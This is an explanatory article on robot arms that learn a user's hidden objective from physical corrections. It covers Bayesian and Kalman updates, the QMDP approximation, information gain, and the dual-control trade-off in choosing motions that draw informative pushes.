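# Robot motion designed to elicit informative physical corrections from people

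## How does a robot learn from being pushed, and why does it usually not seek pushes?

A person who shares a workspace with a robot arm will sooner or later push, pull or twist it, and engineers have mostly treated such contact as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common method, the arm behaves like a spring and damper centred on its planned path. It gives way under a hand, which keeps the person safe, and returns to the plan once the hand lets go. A newer line of research in physical human-robot interaction treats the push as evidence of what the person wants. When someone pushes, pulls or twists a robot because they want the task done differently, they are making a physical correction, and the robot can use it to change how it does the rest of the task.

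Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. The arm can avoid obstacles, but it has no information about whether its user minds coffee passing over the laptop or over the bare table beside it. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop. Because the table is close to the laptop, the push moves the cup away from both, and the robot learns to avoid both, even though the user may not have minded the cup crossing the table. Losey and O'Malley (2018) describe this problem in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*. The error can persist, because an arm that takes a needlessly long route may give the user little reason to intervene again. If the arm had passed over the table once, the user's response, or lack of one, would have helped show whether they minded. This raises the question of whether the arm should move differently in order to be corrected.

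Most robots that learn from corrections use passive learning, which means they use corrections when people make them but do not choose motions to elicit them. They learn this way mainly because they rely on an approximation that makes the learning fast enough to run on a real arm.

### A task with a hidden objective

The fullest account of the method is by Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, who extend earlier work by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Write x for the arm's state (its joint positions and velocities), u_r for the torques the robot commands and u_h for the torques that the person's hand adds. The arm responds to the sum of the two. At each moment the robot should maximise the reward

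r = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²

Here φ is a list of features, measurable aspects of the motion such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the table, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The objective θ is the list of weights the person puts on those features, and only the person knows it. The last term, in which λ is a positive constant, penalizes human effort so that the robot does not rely on the person to move it. It also gives the robot a reason not to provoke pushes, because every push is penalized, however much the robot learns from it.

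If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Because θ is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner cannot see part of the state and has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over the possible objectives. The person's pushes serve as the observations, but they are unusual ones because they also move the arm and lower the reward.

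To get from a push to a belief the robot needs an observation model, an assumption about how likely each correction is, given its own motion and the person's objective. Losey and colleagues assume that

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)

where Q is the reward that the combined torque leads to if the robot acts optimally for θ from then on. Loosely, people push in proportion to what the push gains them. More exactly, the probability of a push grows exponentially with its value, so that good corrections are likely and clumsy ones remain possible. A robot that regards pushes as mere disturbances amounts to the special case in which every push is equally likely whatever θ may be.

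The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what the person wants. In one simulation, it starts with a probability of 0.1 that the person wants the cup carried close to the table. If the person then pushes down in a way that is nine times as likely if they want this than if they don't, the probability rises to 0.5.

In that formula, the probability of a push depends partly on the robot's own action u_r. A push that would be equally likely under every objective does not change the robot's belief, and whether that is the case depends partly on what the arm was doing at the time. So the robot has some control over how informative a push is. An exact solution of the POMDP would use this control by choosing some actions partly for the responses they would bring. Control theorists use the term dual control for actions that both serve the task and reduce later uncertainty.

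### From a push to a new path

Nobody can compute that exact solution for a real arm in real time. The state includes two numbers for every joint and one for every feature. The arm has to respond while the person's hand is still on it, but Losey and colleagues note that a recent solver could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. They therefore reason about whole paths instead of momentary torques.

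The arm starts on the path ξ_r that is best under its current estimate of θ. When the person pushes, the robot works out a deformed path

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h

in which U_h contains the push at the present moment and zeros at every other, and μ sets the size of the deformation. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the push bends a whole stretch of the path into a smooth detour while the endpoints stay fixed. Without that coupling, only the single point under the hand would jump. The robot treats ξ_h as the path that the person had in mind.

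Next it adds up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ(ξ_h) and Φ(ξ_r), and shifts its estimate of the weights by the difference:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The constant α is a learning rate. If the push raises the total for "distance from the laptop" from 4 to 5 and α is 0.2, the weight on that feature goes up by 0.2. The robot then replans the path with the new weights and tracks it with impedance control. Because the push changes a weight and not just a stretch of path, it also affects how the robot moves in places the person never touched. If someone pushes the arm closer to one table, it will also move closer to a second table.

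Losey and colleagues always replan the arm's path from the start of the task, because the arm would never resist a push if they replanned from wherever the person had moved it. The resistance lets the person feel where the arm is set to go, and so judge whether it needs another push.

The update rule may look like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the observation model once that model is written for paths:

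P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

Turning this into a proper probability requires integrating over all possible paths. Losey and colleagues replace the integral with a Gaussian approximation around ξ_r. This assumes that ξ_r is the robot's estimate of the best path, which is not true when the robot deliberately moves in some other way. They add a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights, with variance α, and look for the most probable θ. The effort term does not contain θ, so it drops out. Setting the gradient to zero gives exactly the update above.

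Two further assumptions are easier to relax. The derivation treats successive pushes as independent given θ, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) treats them as a connected series. The rule also assumes that every change in the features is deliberate, but someone who pushes a seven-joint arm to lower the cup towards the table may well tilt the cup too. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a variant that updates only the feature that changed most. In simulations with a clumsy person who tended to pull the arm towards their body, the person had to correct the arm at 5.24 timesteps on average with the full update and 3.56 with the one-feature variant.

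In a study with ten participants, people used less force and time to correct a robot that learned from pushes than one that used impedance control alone, and the learning robot's motion was closer to the intended one. However, participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. In a second study, with twelve participants, the one-feature variant performed better when two features were wrong, but results were mixed when only one was.

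In both studies, the experimenters showed participants the path they were supposed to want and told them to correct the arm towards it, so the robot was sure to get pushes. The results are good evidence that a robot can learn from the corrections it receives, but they don't show how it would do with a user who sees nothing worth correcting.

### Where the reason to probe disappears

Before any of this path arithmetic, Losey and colleagues make a different simplification, the QMDP approximation, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The robot plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. In symbols, with b for the belief,

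Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r, θ) dθ

For each possible objective, the planner computes how good an action would be if the robot knew that objective from then on, then averages these values, weighted by the robot's current belief. This splits a hard problem into the two manageable problems of choosing the best action for the current belief and updating the belief when someone pushes the robot.

An example with invented numbers shows how a robot can lose reward by planning with QMDP. Suppose the arm can follow its planned path or a variant that earns 1 unit less reward, counting the user's effort, but will draw a push that reveals how the user feels about the table. Suppose also that knowing this is worth 4 units over the rest of the task. If the robot can learn it only by taking the variant, the variant is better by 3 units. But QMDP counts the 4 units towards both paths, because it assumes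 that the robot will learn this at the next step whatever the arm does. The variant then rates 1 unit worse, so the robot never takes it.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) says the assumption is that uncertainty "will magically disappear after the next action". Losey and colleagues write that their robot "never actively tries to explore for new information". It also plans without anticipating future pushes.

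To save computation, they also drop the belief and keep only the single most probable θ. The robot then has no measure of its uncertainty, so it cannot tell that it is sure about the laptop but unsure about the table. Even if it had a reason to seek a correction, it would have no way to decide which one to seek.

Losey and colleagues compared their fast method with a full QMDP solution, using a simulated person who behaved as the observation model assumes. Normalised regret (the reward lost relative to ideal behaviour) was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the full solution, so the path-level shortcuts lose little reward. But the full QMDP solution does not explore either, so the comparison does not measure what the robot loses by never probing. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls QMDP policies inherently sub-optimal because they do not explore,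 though the size of the loss will depend on the task.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) gave three reasons for accepting that loss in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, where they used QMDP for an arm that helps a person who is steering it by joystick. The user gives input all the time, so the robot gets information without seeking it. The computation is fast. And users would probably be frustrated by a robot that treated them as an oracle to be consulted, so their robot never opposes the user to gather information.

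The argument from speed also applies to an arm that works on its own beside someone, and the worry about frustration applies more strongly, since answering the robot now takes physical effort. The argument from constant input does not apply well. A joystick user is always steering, while a bystander pushes only when something looks wrong and can go a whole task without touching the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues, who adopted the same approximation, seem to have anticipated this difficulty. They used two features per task in their experiments and remark that with more features the robot will have to work out which of them a person means to correct, "likely requiring active information gathering".

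Later work has mostly tried to learn more from the corrections people already make. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people to study when people intervene as well as what they change. The robot's motion before an intervention was especially useful for predicting corrections, and comparing the corrected motion with the planned motion helped most in inferring the person's goal. The method uses the earlier motion but does not choose it to elicit corrections.

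### Three ways to seek information

A robot that seeks corrections can change the situation it moves in, depart from its best path, or act out a guess about what the person wants.

Losey and O'Malley make corrections more informative by changing the situation in which the robot moves. They replace the learning rate α with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an estimate and its uncertainty, so the robot again has a measure of what it does not know. It then picks the start position, or the layout of a virtual training scene, that will leave the least uncertainty after the next correction. It can do this in advance because the remaining uncertainty in a Kalman filter does not depend on what the correction turns out to be. In the coffee example, they computed where to put the laptop, or where to start the arm, to get the most informative push. A robot in someone's kitchen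 can rarely rearrange the room, but it can often choose where to start. Once it starts, it follows its best guess, so the assumption behind the update rule still holds.

A probing motion is one that the robot chooses at least partly because the person's response will reveal their objective. A robot arm might dip towards a table or pass closer to a laptop than its current estimate of the objective recommends, at a point where people with different objectives would react differently. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a version for joystick control, in which the robot would move the user to a place where the inputs for different goals differ most. It also cites work by Sadigh and colleagues on autonomous cars whose movements help to infer another driver's internal state.

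Exaggeration is an idea taken from legible motion, which is motion shaped so that an observer can quickly tell the robot's goal. When Dragan and Srinivasa had an arm exaggerate its movements in this way, observers predicted its intent sooner and more accurately. That robot knew its goal, but a robot that is unsure of the person's objective can instead display one hypothesis about it, for instance by swinging conspicuously wide of the laptop as if the user cared only about avoiding it. A user who does care about the laptop might leave the arm alone or trim the detour a little, while one who does not would probably pull the arm back towards the direct line. Unlike a perturbed path, an exaggerated one gives the user a fair chance of recognising what the robot has assumed about them, and so of correcting the assumption as well as the movement.

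## Which robot motions make a correction informative?

Whether it is worth swinging wide of the laptop depends on how much the robot can expect to learn from what the user does next. The usual measure is information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief after it sees the person's response. Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits: a robot that gives even odds to two possible objectives has one bit of uncertainty, and a robot that is certain has none. With S for entropy, b for the belief before the response and b′ for the belief after it,

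information gain = S(b) − E[S(b′)]

The robot has to choose its motion before the person responds, so it averages over every response possible under its model, including no push.

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and assigns a 50% probability to its user minding coffee passing over the table. If it goes around the table, the user has no reason to push it, so it learns nothing. If it crosses the table, assume that nine in ten users who mind would push the arm away, and that one in ten of those who don't mind would push it for some other reason. A push then raises the probability that this user minds to 0.9, and no push lowers it to 0.1. Either way, uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the arm crossed the table so fast that every user grabbed it, the robot would get more contact, but the grab would not indicate whether the user minds coffee passing over the table.

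A motion is informative when people with different objectives would respond to it differently and people with the same objective would respond similarly. A jerky motion that draws erratic pushes from everyone is not informative, however varied the pushes are.

### Corrections as noisy measurements

Losey and O'Malley worked out a rule for seeking informative corrections, although they measure uncertainty by a covariance and not by entropy. They treat the objective θ as a hidden quantity that the robot measures, with some error, each time the person corrects it:

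θ_t = θ_{t−1} + m

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ, E)) + n

In the first equation, the person's weights stay constant between corrections apart from a small drift m, since people may not know exactly what they want. In the second, E is the environment (the arm's start position and the layout of things around it), and ξ* is the path the person would like best there. The features of the corrected path ξ_h match those of ξ* up to an error n, because few people can guide a many-jointed arm exactly. Both m and n are Gaussian, with covariances M and N.

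A Kalman filter can then track two things, the estimate of θ and the covariance P of that estimate. The filter needs to know how strongly the measurement depends on θ, which is the job of the sensitivity matrix

H = ∂Φ(ξ*)/∂θ

evaluated at the current estimate. H records how much the features of the person's preferred path would change if their weights changed a little. From it the robot computes the gain K, which takes the place of the fixed learning rate α, and the covariance after the next correction:

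K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

P_next = (I − KH)(P + M)

The correction appears in neither formula, so the robot can pick the environment with the smallest P_next before the person corrects it. Losey and O'Malley measure the size of P_next by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The rule is greedy because it looks only one correction ahead.

A case with one feature shows how much H matters. Let the weight on "distance from the laptop" have a prior variance of 1, let the noise variance be 0.25, and leave out drift. The formulas reduce to

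P_next = 0.25 / (H² + 0.25)

When the arm passes far from the laptop, the preferred path hardly depends on how the user feels about the laptop. With H = 0.1, the gain K is about 0.38, and the variance after a correction is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96. When the arm passes beside the laptop and H = 1, K is 0.8 and the variance falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. A correction reduces entropy by 0.03 bits on the distant path and 1.16 bits on the near one. It would take a hundred corrections on the distant path to bring the variance down to 0.20.

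With a single feature, the environment that leaves the smallest variance also gives the largest information gain. With several features, minimising the norm of P and maximising information gain can favour different environments, because the entropy of a Gaussian depends on the determinant of P. Suppose one environment would leave variances of 0.5 and 0.5 on two independent weights and another would leave 0.1 and 0.9. The second gives lower entropy, since its determinant is 0.09 against 0.25, but the first gives a smaller norm, at 0.71 against 0.91. Losey and O'Malley's rule uses the norm, so it tends to favour learning about the features the robot is least certain of. In their coffee example, the arm started between the laptop and the table when it was equally uncertain about both, and closer to the table when they raised its uncertainty about the table.

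They also have the robot use P differently once nobody is there to correct it. The robot then plans for the worst case among its best estimate and the estimates one standard deviation to either side. An arm that is unsure about the table therefore approaches it while the user can respond and keeps away from it afterwards.

### The simulated test

To test the rule, Losey and O'Malley simulated an arm carrying coffee in 48 possible environments, which differed in the start position and in the positions of the laptop and table. The simulated user wanted the arm to pass over one of the two and avoid the other (true weights of +1 and −1). In every round, the user moved only the worst waypoint on the arm's path towards where it should have been. Losey and O'Malley chose such corrections because their bias violates the filter's assumption about noise.

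The experiment compared a perceptron, which uses the fixed-rate update rule, with a Kalman learner and an active Kalman learner. The perceptron's learning rate matched the average Kalman gain to keep the comparison fair. The perceptron and the plain Kalman learner encountered environments at random, and each ran 100 times. The active learner chose its environments by the greedy rule, and it ran once because its choices were deterministic.

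In one condition, the robot began equally uncertain about both weights. Both Kalman learners learned faster than the perceptron, with lower error in the estimated weights and lower regret over all 48 environments. In the other condition, the robot began with a good estimate of one weight (0.9, with a variance of 0.01) and no knowledge of the other (0, with a variance of 1). Losey and O'Malley found active learning especially advantageous in this second condition. They plot these differences as curves but don't give numbers for them in the text. One would expect this pattern, since a robot that knows neither weight can learn from almost any environment, while a robot missing only one learns little from most randomly chosen environments.

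The test used no human participants and only one set of true weights per condition, so it shows that the rule can work but not how often. The robot chose only its start position and surroundings, and never distorted its path.

### Why the path itself can matter

In this model, a distorted path would teach the robot nothing extra, because the person aims for the path they like best, ξ*, wherever the arm is. If the arm strayed towards the laptop, they would push it further, to the same place, and the corrected path would give the robot the same features.

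People do not correct a robot so thoroughly. Losey and O'Malley's own simulated user moved a single waypoint, and they explain the value of a nearby laptop by pointing out that local corrections leave the features unchanged when it is too far away. The path-level observation model of Losey and colleagues builds this in, because it penalizes a correction by its squared distance from the robot's path. Let each row of a matrix G give the rate at which one feature changes as the path shifts. For small corrections, the shift that the model makes most probable is then

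ξ_h − ξ_r = Gᵀθ / 2λ

The person's weights affect the correction only through Gᵀθ, and G depends on where the arm is. Suppose the laptop feature stops changing once the cup is half a metre from the laptop. On a path a metre away, the laptop feature's row of G is zero, so a user who cares about the laptop makes the same correction as one who does not. If the arm bends its path to within half a metre, the row is no longer zero and the two users make different corrections. A probing motion can therefore make a correction more informative, as a better start position did in the simulation, without anyone rearranging the environment.

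### Features that move together

A large response is still of limited use if several explanations fit it. When the laptop is at the edge of the table, pushing the robot away from the laptop also pushes it away from the table. The two rows of G are then alike, so the correction depends only on the sum of the two weights.

If the Kalman filter starts with a variance of 1 on each weight and each correction measures their sum, again with a noise variance of 0.25, the first correction reduces each variance to 0.56 and the second to 0.53. Further corrections can't reduce it below 0.5, because they improve the robot's estimate of the sum without showing how much each weight contributes. If, after the first correction, the arm instead crosses a stretch of table well away from the laptop, a push there measures the table weight alone. The variance on the table weight then falls to 0.17. The variance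 on the laptop weight also falls, to 0.31, because the robot can subtract its new estimate of the table weight from its estimate of the sum.

Features can also change together because of the person's body and the arm's joints, as when a push that lowers the cup also tilts it. In the twelve-person study by Losey and colleagues, the one-feature update led to significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction for both the cup's tilt and its height. But when only the height needed correcting, the robot's final estimate of the height was worse than with the full update. The one-feature update assumes that the feature that changed most is the one the person meant to correct, so it corrects the wrong feature when a push meant to change the height changes the tilt more.

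*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* relies on later pushes to resolve the ambiguity. In its main example, two robot arms carry a bag of groceries. The user can handle only one arm at a time, so pushing it away from an obstacle also squeezes the bag. A robot that learned from this push alone would infer that the user likes the bag squeezed. The method instead scores each candidate objective on the whole series of corrected paths, giving earlier paths less weight and penalizing effort. A second push that restores the bag's shape then counts against that inference, but the robot has to wait for the user to make it.

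A probe could separate height from tilt by lowering the cup while holding it level, which spares the user the clumsy downward push. If the user leaves the arm alone, the robot has some evidence that they want the cup low. If they twist the gripper, the correction is only about tilt. Similarly, the arm should pass close to either the table or the laptop while keeping its distance from the other.

This works only for features that the robot already represents. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), twelve people physically corrected a robot arm, and the researchers analysed the pushes as if the robot had known only some of the features. Even pushes that the known features explained poorly noticeably changed what the robot would have learned about those features, so trusting every push equally would have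 taught it things nobody intended. If the user is pushing the arm away from a cat and the robot has no feature for cats, a well-designed probe near the table may only make it more confident in a wrong conclusion about the table.

### What the robot learns when nobody pushes

The examples so far assume that every motion draws a correction, as does Losey and O'Malley's rule. In the Kalman example, the path beside the laptop leaves a variance of 0.20 only if the user corrects it. If they do so a quarter of the time, perhaps because the arm is already nearly right, and the robot learns nothing otherwise, the expected variance is 0.80. A path with half the sensitivity (H = 0.5) leaves a variance of 0.5 after a correction, but if it draws one nine times in ten, the expected variance is 0.55. This second path is then the better choice, but the greedy rule would still pick the one beside the laptop.

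The robot could also treat the absence of a push as evidence, but the methods described so far do this badly. Under the update rule of Losey and colleagues, ξ_h equals ξ_r when nobody touches the arm, so the estimate doesn't change. A Kalman filter that treated the untouched path as a corrected one would also keep its estimate, but would cut its variance to 0.20, as if the user had examined the path and endorsed it. If the user wasn't watching, the robot would become confident for no reason. The original observation model doesn't help either, because it spreads probability over a continuous range of pushes and so gives a push of exactly zero a probability of zero.

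Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, took non-intervention seriously as feedback. They treated both a driver's interventions and their absence as constraints on the learner's estimate of how good its actions were. In a real and simulated driving task, the system learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of expert control. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give an explicit probability for an intervention:

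P(intervene) = F(Q_human − Q_robot − c)

Here Q_human is the value of what the person would do, Q_robot is the value of what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and F is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A person steps in when the improvement is clearly worth the effort. If they don't, the robot's action was probably good enough, or at least not bad enough to be worth correcting.

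The effort cost c explains why a small probe can fail. Suppose the robot gives even odds to whether its user minds the arm passing over the table, and set c at 1. If a pass over the table lowers the motion's value by 2 units for a user who minds and by nothing for anyone else, then 84% of those who mind will push and 16% of the others will. No push lowers the probability that the user minds from 0.5 to 0.16, so it is as informative as a push. The expected gain is 0.37 bits. If the arm only clips the corner of the table, lowering the value by 0.5 units for a user who minds, 31% of those who mind will push and still 16% of the others. No push then lowers the probability only to 0.45, and the expected gain is 0.02 bits. The loss in value is a quarter of what it was, but the gain in information is about a sixteenth, because most users who mind will tolerate the smaller intrusion.

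A very large probe has the opposite problem. If the path is so odd that nearly everyone intervenes, the robot can learn only from how people push, not from whether they push.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model on four simulated tasks, where it matched or beat all five alternatives after fifteen episodes. The simulated people intervened according to the same model, so these results don't show that real people intervene this way. *RLIF* (2023) uses a simpler rule, in which an expert steps in with a fixed probability when their action is better than the robot's by a set margin, and cautions that the rule may not fully represent human behaviour.

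Studies of real users suggest that a gap in value only partly explains when people correct a robot. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through a teleoperation interface and tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, which contradicts the assumption that a correction is always an improvement. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 physical corrections from 120 people to train a model that predicts whether and when someone will intervene, partly so that designers could one day plan motions that elicit informative corrections. A model given seven features of the motion, such as how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how steady its velocity was, predicted interventions better than one given only the path's efficiency.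 A probe that makes the arm look hesitant may therefore draw a push unrelated to the table.

Many of the people in that study waited until the end of the task to intervene, so a robot getting halfway across the table untouched doesn't yet show that its user approves. Wang and Fitzgerald, who later reanalysed 876 of these corrections, suggest interpreting uncorrected motion more cautiously. They assumed only that, in the run-up to a push, the robot's behaviour looked a little worse to the person at each moment than at the one before, not that the person approved of any of it. Using this ordering alone, their model inferred the person's goal about as well as a version that also used the corrected path, and the difference was not significant. But all 876 cases ended in a push, so they don't show how much a robot can learn from a person who never touches it.

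## When is a correction worth the task progress it costs?

Information gain ranks motions by how much the robot can expect to learn from the person's response. It doesn't account for how much worse the task goes, or how much effort the user spends on corrections, when the arm takes a path the user dislikes. Any benefit comes in later runs, when the robot acts on what it learned. Control theorists have studied this trade-off since 1960, mostly for machines and chemical plants with unknown parameters.

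### Dual control

According to Heirung, Paulson and colleagues (2018), in *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty*, Feldbaum was the first to see that a controller with reducible uncertainty has to use its inputs both to direct the system and to probe it for informative data. Feldbaum introduced the idea in *Dual control theory. I* (1960), the first of four papers. He derived the general form of the optimal algorithm in *Dual control theory. II* (1960) and extended it to controlled objects with memory in *Dual control theory. IV* (1961).

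An action has a dual effect if it changes the controller's uncertainty as well as the state of the system. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) formally defines a control input as having a dual effect if, with nonzero probability, it can affect the variance (or a higher central moment) of a hidden quantity, or the entropy of a hidden category. If inputs can affect the estimate but not its uncertainty, control theorists call the system neutral, and probing it is pointless.

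A robot that learns from pushes can affect how much it learns, so the system is not neutral. In Losey and O'Malley's Kalman filter, the arm's start position changes the sensitivity H, which determines how much variance remains after the next correction. In the standard textbook problem, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the controller cannot change the sensitivity. Tse (1974) points out in *Adaptive Dual Control Methods* that the optimal controller therefore never probes.

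The textbook problem also has certainty equivalence, meaning that the best policy is to act as if the current estimate were the truth. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, argued that for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds whatever the cost weights if and only if the controls have no dual effect on the variance. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, found a mistake in one half of the proof. In their counterexample, a sensor reports nothing at the first step and only the sign of the state at the second. The first input affects how much that sign reveals, but the input that is best for the task also leaves the least uncertainty, so certainty equivalence still holds. Similarly, a robot arm has no need to probe if its best path for the task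 is also its most informative one.

The other half of the theorem still holds, so acting on the best estimate loses nothing in such problems, where actions cannot affect uncertainty. Losey and colleagues' robot plans for its most probable θ, which is a form of certainty equivalence, but the guarantee does not apply because the robot's actions do affect its uncertainty. Simpkins, de Callafon and Todorov make the general point in *Optimal trade-off between exploration and exploitation* that a controller can trade exploration against exploitation only if its actions depend on how uncertain it is.

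Tse distinguishes "accidental" from "deliberate" learning. A controller learns accidentally when it uses past measurements but plans without considering future ones, as a robot does when it learns passively from pushes. An ordinary passive learner plans as if it will learn nothing more, the opposite of the QMDP assumption, but under either assumption, the plan doesn't depend on what a motion might reveal.

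### Information that is worth nothing

An optimal dual controller doesn't seek information for its own sake. In principle one can find it by solving Bellman's equation over both the state x and the belief b:

V(x, b) = min_u { cost(x, u) + E[V(x′, b′)] }

Here V is the lowest expected cost from now to the end, and x′ and b′ are the state and belief after the next step. The equation has no entropy term, so a sharper belief helps only if it lowers V by leading to better actions later. Hu and Fisac conclude that the optimal policy probes people only as far as this improves the robot's expected performance.

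Suppose there is a pile of papers on the desk that the user will throw away tonight. The robot assigns a 50% probability to the user minding coffee passing over the papers. If it carries the cup over them and the user's response settles the question, the information gain is 1 bit, but the value of information is zero because no later run depends on the answer.

If a is the robot's later choice, o the person's response and L(a, θ) the loss from that choice under the objective θ,

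value of information = min_a E[L(a, θ)] − E_o[min_a E[L(a, θ) | o]]

The left-hand term is the robot's expected loss if it chooses using its current belief. The other term is its expected loss if it sees the person's response before choosing. If the robot's observation model is right, the difference is never negative, because the robot could always ignore the response. The difference is zero whenever every possible response would lead to the same choice.

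Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, show where this value enters a controller's calculations. They approximate the expected cost as the sum of three parts. One is the cost if the estimates were exact. A caution term covers uncertainty that the present action cannot reduce but can make more or less harmful. The probing term, for a decision at step k with N steps in all, is

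½ Σ_j tr[W(j)Σ(j)], for j from k+1 to N−1

where Σ(j) is the covariance that will remain after the measurement at step j, and W(j) is a matrix that converts it into cost. W is roughly the value of future information. For the pile of papers its entry is zero, so shrinking that variance to nothing would not lower the cost at all.

Bar-Shalom and Tse tested their approximate control method on a two-step problem in which the effect of the input, called the gain, was unknown. They simulated seven cases 10,000 times each. In one case the prior mean of the gain was zero, so the expected effect of any input was also zero. A certainty-equivalent controller and three others therefore applied no input in the first step. They learned nothing about the gain, and their average cost was 24.10. The optimal first input, 1.67, reduced the average cost to 17.60. Bar-Shalom and Tse's method applied a larger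 first input than the optimum, 2.40, and its average cost was 18.70.

Probing mattered much less in the other six cases. A controller that ignored future measurements came within 5% of the optimal cost every time and did better than the method that probed. It already had a reason to apply an input, so it learned about the gain without trying to. A two-step problem leaves little time to benefit from learning, so we can't infer much about a household robot from the size of these differences. But the case with zero gain shows the need to look for default actions that produce no evidence.

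Solving Bellman's equation over beliefs is too slow for most real problems. Mesbah (2018), in *Stochastic model predictive control with active uncertainty learning*, surveys the approximations. The simplest add a term to the task cost that rewards reducing uncertainty. Heirung and colleagues, including Mesbah, warn that it is hard to make such a controller probe only when probing helps. A robot rewarded for all information, useful or not, would carry coffee over the papers to prompt a correction.

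### Two routes round a laptop

The following example uses invented numbers to calculate the loss from a probing motion. A robot arm carries coffee past a laptop once per run, by either a long route or a short one. The robot assigns probability 0.7 to the person preferring the long route and 0.3 to the short route. Taking the long route incurs a loss of 1 per run if the person prefers the short one, and taking the short route incurs a loss of 2 per run if they prefer the long one. On the short route, the person pushes the arm with probability 0.9 if they dislike the route and 0.1 if they like it. They never push on the long route. Each push adds a loss of 0.5 for the person's effort.

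Given its current belief, the robot expects to lose 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 on the long way and 0.7 × 2 = 1.40 on the short way. If it considers only the current run, it takes the long way. No one pushes it there, so its belief stays at 0.7 and its expected loss stays at 0.30 on every run.

If the robot takes the short way once as a probe, its expected loss on the task is 1.40. The chance of a push is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which adds 0.33 for effort. The total expected loss is 1.73, which is 1.43 more than for the long way.

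If the person pushes, the probability that they prefer the long way rises to 0.63/0.66, or 0.95, and the robot keeps to the long way. If they don't push, the probability falls to 0.07/0.34, or 0.21, and the robot does better to take the short way, which has an expected loss of 0.41 a run against 0.79 for the long way. The robot can still choose wrongly for later runs. With probability 0.03, the person wanted the short way but pushed, and they lose 1 a run. With probability 0.07, they wanted the long way but did not push, and they lose 2 a run. The expected loss on each later run is therefore 0.03 + 0.14 = 0.17.

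The value of the information is 0.30 − 0.17 = 0.13 per later run, and the probe breaks even after 1.43/0.13 = 11 of them. This assumes that the robot learns nothing further and leaves out the effort of any later pushes. On the same assumptions, other numbers give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Further runs needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| A push costs 2 | 19 |
| On the probing run only, a wrong short way costs 0.5 | 3 |
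| Prior probability of the long way is 0.6 | 5 |
| Prior probability of the long way is 0.8 | 89 |
| Prior probability of the long way is 0.9 | Never |

A probe is worth more when more runs remain, because the robot loses task progress once and benefits on every later run. A robot that carries one cup for a visitor should not probe, while one that will serve the same person every morning for a year probably should. It should also probe early, since each run it waits leaves one fewer on which to use what it learns.

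The easiest change for a designer to make is to lower the stakes of the probing run. The robot could probe with an empty cup, which might reduce the penalty for wrongly taking the short way from 2 to 0.5. The probe would then break even after 3 runs. This assumes people push as readily when the cup is empty, but many might not bother.

The prior has the largest effect in the table. At 0.9, no single response changes what the robot does. A push confirms that it should take the long way, and an undisturbed run only brings the odds to even, where the long way is still safer. The expected information gain is 0.21 bits, nearly half of the 0.46 bits in the original example, but the value of information is zero. It reaches zero at a prior of about 0.82, above which the robot would need several undisturbed runs in a row before it changed its route.

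The robot also doesn't need to probe when it gives the long way a probability below one third. The short way is then already its better choice, and it gets informative pushes without seeking them. Between one third and one half, certainty equivalence is not cautious enough. At 0.4, a robot that acts on the most probable objective takes the short way, with an expected loss of 0.80, although the long way has an expected loss of only 0.60.

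Heirung and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed the value of active learning in a simple system that followed one of two models. Active learning had no value if the true model was already known. It had little value near the system's resting point, where mistakes did little harm and passive learning would identify the model with little loss of performance anyway. Its value was highest when the system was far from that point and the two models had nearly equal probability.

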